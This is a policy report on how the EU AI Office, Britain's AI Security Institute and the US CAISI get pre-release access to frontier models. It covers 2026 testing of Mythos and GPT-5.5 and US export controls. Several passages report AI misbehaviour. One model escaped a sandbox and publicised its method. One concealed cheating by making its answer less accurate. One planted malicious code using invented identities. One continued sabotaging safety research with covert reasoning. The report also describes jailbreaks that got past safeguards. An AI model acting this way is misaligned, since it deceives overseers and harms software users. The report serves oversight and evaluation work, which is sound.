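# Access to frontier AI models before release: the EU AI Office compared with the British and American institutes

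## The three testing bodies and what access to a model means

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often give outside testers pre-deployment access, which means use of a model before customers or the public get it. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for ways around the developer's safeguards. Many testers are private groups, but this report compares three public bodies: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office. The British and American bodies test models with the developers' agreement. The AI Office supervises the same developers under the AI Act, an EU law with binding duties for general-purpose models, and has been able to demand access since 2 August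 2026.

The EU has the strongest formal powers of the three, but in April 2026 Britain got further in practice. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to approved partners. Six days later the British institute, AISI, published its own results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a level at which every model had failed until April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

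The EU had nothing comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, drawing on reporting by Politico, found that the AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but nobody would say whether the office had access to Mythos. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had tried for weeks to get access to the model and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

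In April, the AI Office's enforcement powers were still four months away. Anthropic had also not put Mythos Preview on the open market, and Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, told Politico that this was why the law had left the EU on the sidelines. Both points make the EU's position a little less surprising, but neither explains why Anthropic did not volunteer the model to Brussels, as it had to London.

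### Who the testers are

The British government launched UK AISI on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in 2025. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was about four months old, according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government scrapped that department. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement of the closure to 21 July. UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister.

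The British institute is well staffed for its age, with £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical employees by The Decoder's count. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) credits it with assessing 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But it has no legal power over the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that it cannot compel anyone to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It also cannot fine a company or stop a release. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a separate British regulator with these powers, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out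 legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

CAISI, the American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department, which announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Like UK AISI, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to compel access or punish a refusal. Its emphasis differs from UK AISI's. Hurel and colleagues note that the government refocused it on national security in 2025, and its tasks now include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in AI systems built by America's adversaries.

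The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares its functions with those of UK AISI. Both bodies develop ways of testing models and watch for unforeseen risks, but only the AI Office supervises how companies apply a law and investigates possible breaches of it. When Thurnherr and colleagues wrote, in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had evaluated none and was still trying to hire a lead scientific adviser.

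The AI Office has since grown to more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It has had enforcement powers since August 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. It can also impose fines. A company that shows the AI Office something alarming is therefore showing it to a body that may later act against it, which is not the case with UK AISI or CAISI.

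News reports often confuse the AI Office with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA is based in Greece, is not part of the Commission, and works on protecting networks. It does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The two are easy to confuse because headlines about either tend to say "the EU". In May 2026, for instance, The Parliament Magazine wrote that OpenAI was sharing a model with the AI Office. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that Regnier said on 11 May that nobody yet knew whether the access would go to ENISA, the AI Office or DG CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

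In September 2026 Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The testing may well help Europe defend its networks, but ENISA's access does not mean that the regulator has the model. Regnier also left open whether ENISA may pass on its findings.

### From training to general release

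"Before release" can cover a long period, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public report on the model's abilities and risks, gives unusually exact dates.

During training Anthropic saved snapshots, copies of the model at successive points, and some versions had no safeguards. Early signs suggested that the model was very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. The restricted release followed six weeks later, on 7 April, to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The last stage would have been general release to anyone who wants to pay, but *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the partner programme, ruled that out for this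 model.

Hurel and colleagues define a pre-deployment evaluation as one that takes place before a model's release, typically on a development snapshot. For an ordinary model, that means some weeks between late training and launch. The definition is harder to apply to a restricted release, because a tester can get access after the first outside users but months before the public. It is also unclear when the release of Mythos Preview began, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, according to the Glasswing announcement. UK AISI tested the model while it was unavailable to the public, but its write-up gives no date for the start of its access, so it is uncertain whether the institute had the model before the first partners. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 in September were not pre-deployment tests in the strict sense, because approved partners had been using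 the model since June.

Internal use deserves more attention than it gets. The worst behaviour Anthropic recorded came from early versions being used or tested inside the company. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape a sealed-off computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. A government tester who gets access shortly before launch arrives after this period of internal use. Whether the AI Act covers that period is legally disputed, because most of its duties begin with "placing on the market", meaning the first supply of a model in the EU in the course of business.

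### What a tester can receive

"Access", like "release", can mean several things. Hurel and colleagues sort it into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access gives a full view. Their paper, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and explicitly excludes government regulators, but the levels can describe what any tester sees. A finer division helps when comparing governments, starting with two kinds of access that involve no testing.

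The most limited kind of access is a briefing, in which an agency learns only what the developer chooses to tell it. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had one in April. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said that talks with Anthropic had given the agency meaningful insight into how Mythos works, but no chance to test it.

Access to documents allows closer scrutiny. Anthropic blacked out parts of its public risk report on Mythos Preview and promised to show the hidden text to some external reviewers, who would say whether the cuts were appropriate. A reader of the full text can follow how the company reached its conclusions and look for gaps in the argument, but needs access to the model to repeat the experiments.

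The first level of access that allows actual testing is the ordinary API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The tester sees what any paying user sees, which works well for judging safeguards but poorly for judging the capabilities behind them. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A tester with a normal Fable 5 account could establish how reliably it refuses to attack a network, but would learn little about how well it could carry out the attack.

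Some tests require an API with the safeguards removed. UK AISI had this in July 2026, when it ran cybersecurity tests with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately on. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* recounts that in one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over the person who had to approve it. A human rejected the code. The institute stressed that the set-up did not resemble commercial use, which is fair, but testing through an ordinary account might never have revealed the behaviour.

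Visible reasoning is the working text that many models write before they answer. Hurel and colleagues place the raw version at the grey-box level. An episode from the *System Card* shows its value. An early version of Mythos Preview came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method it had been told not to use. It then reasoned that its submission should not be too accurate. Someone who saw only the submission would have seen a decent estimate and no sign of cheating.

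When a model's reasoning text is ambiguous, the tester has to look inside the model, which requires its weights (the numbers that training produces) or at least its activations (the values that pass through the network as it works). Anthropic's own researchers examined their model's activations during such episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and with avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning left the matter unclear. Testers may also request source code, which can show how the filters around a model work, something the weights alone cannot show. Developers guard all of this closely because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Hurel and colleagues find that, at every level, deeper access gives better evidence but creates a larger security risk.

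An agency that "has access" to a model may therefore have more or less access than another agency described the same way. ENISA received Mythos 5, the version with the relevant safeguards lifted, which gave it much more access than the BSI had in April. Regnier did not say whether ENISA can also read the model's raw reasoning or inspect its internals.

### The models that recur

Most of the evidence on who got what concerns a handful of releases from 2026.

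- Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic): in internal use from 24 February, restricted release on 7 April. UK AISI published its test results on 13 April.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI): the cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to share with the EU in May. Some reports simply call it GPT-5.5.
- Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic): released in June. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. By 15 June US restrictions had cut off users outside the United States from both, as French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) records.
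- Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic): the successor to Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. By 6 October Anthropic was offering it to approved security professionals.
- GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI): in ENISA's hands by 10 September, when Regnier mentioned that the agency had received it before it got Mythos 5.

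## How voluntary testing works in Britain and the United States

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model, so their tests depend on developers' promises. The first came in November 2023 at an AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before release. The developers did not sign a contract or set a deadline.

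In April 2024 Politico reported, citing unnamed people, that despite the promise, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to give the British institute a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the idea was good but very hard to put into practice.

The American institute, CAISI, announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its earlier name, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Later in 2024 the British and American institutes ran their first joint tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In 2026 UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was worse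 at hacking than the leading closed American models.

CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, and allow for work in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of the government may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That number is not directly comparable with the 30 models credited to UK AISI, because CAISI counts evaluations and may have evaluated one model several times.

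The announcement does not specify a minimum period of access or who decides what CAISI may publish, the terms an outsider would most want to know. Following a single model through the arrangement is a better way to see how it works in practice.

### A test from handover to publication

GPT-5.5 is the best-documented recent case. Both institutes tested it, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, describes what they did and calls both exercises pre-deployment testing.

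Each institute received two snapshots of the model. The first was close to the version customers would get, and the second refused dangerous requests less often. CAISI's cybersecurity specialists used the first and switched to the second when the first refused a request. Providing a less restricted model seems to be normal practice in the United States, as NIST says developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

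UK AISI also wanted to know whether an attacker could get past the safeguards, which it could only test with them switched on. GPT-5.5 has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Outside the model, a fast filter picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model reads those and blocks high-risk answers. Testers need the final version of every layer, which may not exist until shortly before launch.

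OpenAI gives no dates for either institute's access, but it says that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio tested snapshots that differed slightly from the released model and planned to repeat its tests on the final version.

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 on biology and hacking. With other government agencies, it examined whether the model could help trained biologists in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a version of the older GPT-5 that had not been trained to refuse requests. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking exercises, but specialists who probed it by hand saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. These findings come from OpenAI's summaries, which give no scores, so readers cannot judge the size of that gain.

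UK AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got the model to answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including requests spread over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reports that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from separate campaigns by other outside testers. This offers some reassurance but does not replace a retest by UK AISI.

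Developers have a good deal of control over what testers publish. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, collected the companies' rules in late 2025, partly from a survey of the companies. Testers who use an OpenAI model before launch are under a confidentiality agreement and need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI lets them check its summary for factual errors but has the final say on what goes into the system card. After launch, they may publish tests of the released version without approval. Anthropic also allows independent publication, after a company review that can lead to redactions. Google DeepMind's own experts rate the severity of what outside testers find and write the reports.

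These rules apply to outside evaluators in general, and the government institutes may have negotiated better terms. UK AISI publishes a lot under its own name. Anthropic also printed the institute's conclusions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the institute's own words, including several unflattering ones.

### What the British tests measured

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview with two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other is a simulated network attack with 32 steps, called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

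AISI capped each attempt on the network at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at the cap, so a determined attacker with more money might do better. On the other hand, the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is hard to interpret.

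UK AISI did not say in April whether it had tested the model before the restricted release, but its later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the work "pre-deployment testing". The system card that Anthropic published on 7 April also describes hacking tests that an unnamed outside partner ran on an early snapshot, with the same pattern of success on a company network and failure on an industrial one. Its description of the simulations matches, almost word for word, a passage that Anthropic's June system card credits to UK AISI. The partner was very probably UK AISI, which would mean that it had results before the announcement, though it may still have started after the first partners.

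OpenAI's system card makes the order clear for GPT-5.5, but the scores are less clear. UK AISI has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported from the institute's results that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time at the expert level and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The difference is within the margin of error. The percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, which would mean that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

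Other documents give different numbers for the same models. OpenAI's system card puts GPT-5.5 at 66.7% on expert tasks, plus or minus 15.9 points, and UK AISI's April write-up had put Mythos Preview at 73%. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts according to OpenAI, two according to The Decoder and three according to AISI's later post. None of these sources explains the changes. The institute may have used different snapshots or repeated the runs, and with only ten attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. This evidence is too weak to rank the two models. More importantly, the results suggest that within weeks of Mythos Preview, a second company had a model of roughly the same hacking ability, which it put on general sale.

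Snapshots of a model can differ in capability even when they share a name, so it matters which one a government tests. After its April write-up, UK AISI received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that had tested only the earlier snapshot would have underestimated the model.

By June the institute had built a harder network, Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine and some outdated protocols disabled. No model had finished it. The best attempts had reached step 21 of 23, and Mythos 5 got that far more consistently than the other models. On The Last Ones, Mythos 5 matched the newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, with six successes in ten attempts.

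UK AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it as a researcher. The model did not start any sabotage on its own. The testers then gave it records of work in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two recent Opus models. In 69% of the cases where it continued and the record included reasoning, its reasoning did not match its visible output, which the institute treats as covert behaviour.

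The institute cautioned that a model may never meet such a half-finished act of sabotage in real use, and that Mythos 5 was good at telling tests from real work when asked to. Still, an ordinary customer could not have produced the finding. Anthropic gave the institute the model's full reasoning text and access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which the public interface does not provide. Developers can evidently grant deep access, but they are less willing to give evaluators time.

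### How long testers get

Developers rarely publish the length of access, and the figures that exist do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Tester | Length of access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Whichever outside evaluator had longest | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Whichever outside evaluator had longest | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Future of Life Institute |
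| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | Whichever outside evaluator had longest | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | UK AISI | About a week | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| Fable 5, hacking safeguards only (Anthropic, 2026) | UK AISI | A few hours plus about 2 days of testing | Anthropic |

The companies themselves reported the figures for GPT-5, Gemini and Grok, and each figure is for the tester given the most time. None shows that UK AISI or CAISI had that long. According to the Future of Life Institute, UK AISI had access to an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic launched the model. The Fable 5 figure covers only the safeguards. UK AISI also had early snapshots of the underlying model, but Anthropic does not say for how long. The evidence does not establish that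 governments get less time than private testers, and it does not suggest that they get much more.

The Fable 5 test suggests how a short testing period limits what testers can find. Within a few hours, UK AISI's experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack by itself. They were still working towards a complete long attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute called its findings interim results from "a compressed testing window", part of which it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks. It warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by the hours spent.

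Anthropic had written that it expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on how "survive" is defined. Anthropic was mainly worried about a technique that would get the model to do most or all hacking tasks, and UK AISI had not reliably achieved that. But UK AISI was making progress, and another week of testing before release might have shown whether it could.

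### Where the arrangement breaks

Unlike a tester with legal powers, UK AISI could not ask for that week, and this is the clearest weakness of voluntary testing. The institute found a way around at least some safeguards on both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and each developer knew this but released its model while an important check was incomplete. To their credit, both companies disclosed this in their system cards, but they did so on launch day, too late to influence the launch.

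Both companies may have made the right decision. Anthropic had other evidence about its safeguards, and OpenAI had repaired those of its safeguards that UK AISI broke. The problem is that each company had a product to sell and UK AISI had no say in its decision. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had similar scores on the British hacking tests, but Anthropic limited its model to selected partners while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public with extra safeguards. The test results were compatible with either policy.

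Testing can also come late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after the model was in broad internal use. xAI said it completed such tests of Grok 4 before that stage, but did not name the testers. Because testing is voluntary, a government institute cannot require a company to complete it before broad internal use.

UK AISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models. In September 2026, while Washington was asking to see new American models before foreign governments did, Anthropic left the institute out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. It was the first time the company had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week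 earlier. The institute's access to frontier models therefore depends on which companies are willing at the time. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### What developers gain

Developers can refuse testing but often agree to it. The most obvious benefit to them is having skilled attackers test their models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A company would much rather hear about a jailbreak from the institute than read about it online after launch.

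Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that these attackers are hard to replace. The company ran a public competition on an older model with very similar safeguards and paid people who broke them. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work. They produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, both fairly simple. UK AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within hours, a weakness that the contest had not revealed. The comparison is not quite fair, because contestants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and they had to complete whole tasks.

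Governments also have information that companies lack. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it cannot easily find out which threats worry intelligence agencies or test a model against classified information. CAISI can arrange both. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for AI testing, which is useful to a company that sells to federal agencies or worries about regulation. The agreements are clearly meant to benefit developers too, since NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among their purposes.

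Voluntary testing also makes companies' claims more credible. When a company announces that its model is too dangerous to sell, people reasonably suspect marketing. The Decoder mentions critics who thought that Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. UK AISI could not determine the company's motives, but within a week it confirmed that the model's hacking ability was real.

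Testing by the institutes can also help a developer comply with European rules. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice generally commit to having independent outsiders assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of how companies meet that commitment lists work by UK AISI for Anthropic, and by both UK AISI and CAISI for OpenAI.

Developers give up little in return. Testing takes up staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but the developer chooses the snapshot and the launch date, and neither institute can fine it over the results. The arrangement is less secure for Britain than for the United States, because an American company that wants classified testing and a friendly contact in its own government can get both from CAISI. UK AISI has to compete on skill, where it has an advantage. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers UK AISI's overall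 capacity greater than CAISI's, according to The Next Web.

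## How Washington came to decide who sees American models first

UK AISI mostly tests models from American companies, so the US government can restrict the institute's work without Britain's agreement. It began doing so in 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme to give American agencies early access to new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two Anthropic models. By September the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Only the Commerce Department's ban was compulsory, but the companies seem to have mostly complied with the other measures too.

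### The executive order of 2 June

According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had invited leading AI executives to a late May signing of a nearly identical draft of the order, but abruptly postponed it.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. The process starts with a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

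The 30 days are counted back from the first release to partners, which may come long before the public launch. In a restricted release like Mythos Preview's, American agencies could therefore have the model before Apple or Microsoft. Thirty days is the maximum, but even 15 would be long by recent standards, since SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days.

CAISI, the developers' usual contact for testing, does not appear in the order. Its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role, while the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work.

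The order does not mention foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets it as giving Washington access before any other organisation or country. The order would have that effect if a foreign testing body counts as a "trusted partner", a term it does not define. But it does not instruct developers to withhold models from allies.

The order also does not compel developers to take part, so one that ignored the framework would not be breaking the law. It expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could hardly have created such a requirement by order, because he would have needed an existing law or a new one from Congress, and without either the courts would quickly have stopped him.

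### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The ban therefore also covered the foreign staff of agencies such as UK AISI and ENISA.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

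The trouble began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the ban did very little to keep these capabilities from foreigners. This account comes from the company the government had just punished, but there is little to compare it with because the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

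The US government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as had UK AISI. This voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from a compulsory order three days after the release.

The directive's legal basis is open to question. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether this applies to an AI model that people use over the internet. The answers a foreign user might get do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic nevertheless treated the directive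 as binding and complied while arguing against it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

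Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI's good opinion of the old safeguards makes the ban harder to understand, unless the agencies disagreed.

In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic also promised to give chosen US government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. Anthropic presented this as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. The timing suggests that the promises also helped to end the dispute, although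 the company did not describe them as a condition.

After 30 June the export controls no longer stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 abroad. But the company restored access for American organisations first and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including international ones. The government therefore kept some say over who got the model after its order lapsed.

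### Requests that are hard to refuse

On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Both details appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

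It is not entirely clear how much control the government had over the preview. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation, which could mean much less government control. OpenAI also said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Critics on both sides of American politics think "voluntary" no longer means much. *What Should Be Done*, from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June 2026 that the executive order had really set up compulsory approval of new models, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress also conceded that none of the government's steps amounts to a licensing regime alone, but argued that together they do, because every developer has seen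 what happened to Anthropic.

This is persuasive as an account of the pressure on companies. A developer that had watched the government remove a rival's main product within hours would think carefully before refusing a request. Anthropic had more reason than most to be careful, because the Defense Department had been trying since February to designate it a "supply chain risk". Still, neither think tank has evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI over GPT-5.6, and the company may have thought a delay of under two weeks was worth accepting for good relations. The difference between pressure and law also matters, because the government can withdraw a request as quickly as it made it, without a court ruling or a vote in Congress.

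The framework might answer some of these questions, but the administration reportedly declined to publish it after completing it in early August. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which is the crucial question for Britain.

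### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access and that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model, so that fact does not depend on the unnamed officials.

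Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left out the institute. It came closest in its launch announcement, where it said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad.

A limit on customers is a poor reason to exclude a tester, because testers normally get a model before customers do. UK AISI was also testing Mythos 5 in July, soon after Anthropic restored access to it, starting with American organisations. The reference to the US government is more revealing, because it suggests that Anthropic did not regard foreign access as its decision alone.

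The institute still had some access to the new model. On the same day, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release, describing it, as with the previous pair, as the same model with extra safeguards. From 1 September, British testers could presumably attack those safeguards as any customer could, but they did not have the less restricted version and had no chance to report problems with it before launch.

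At almost the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as usual. So either whatever kept Mythos 5.1 from the British did not apply to every American model, or OpenAI handled it differently.

### The request to hold models back

A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House. Politico had two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Politico could get no comment from Anthropic,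 Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither heard back from the White House. The report is therefore well supported, but nobody has confirmed it on the record or published the text of the request.

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

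The security argument makes some sense for models that are very good at finding software flaws. If American agencies test such a model first, they can look for weaknesses in their own networks and repair them before more people have the model. The argument makes less sense for excluding UK AISI, a close ally's testing body that had already handled Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

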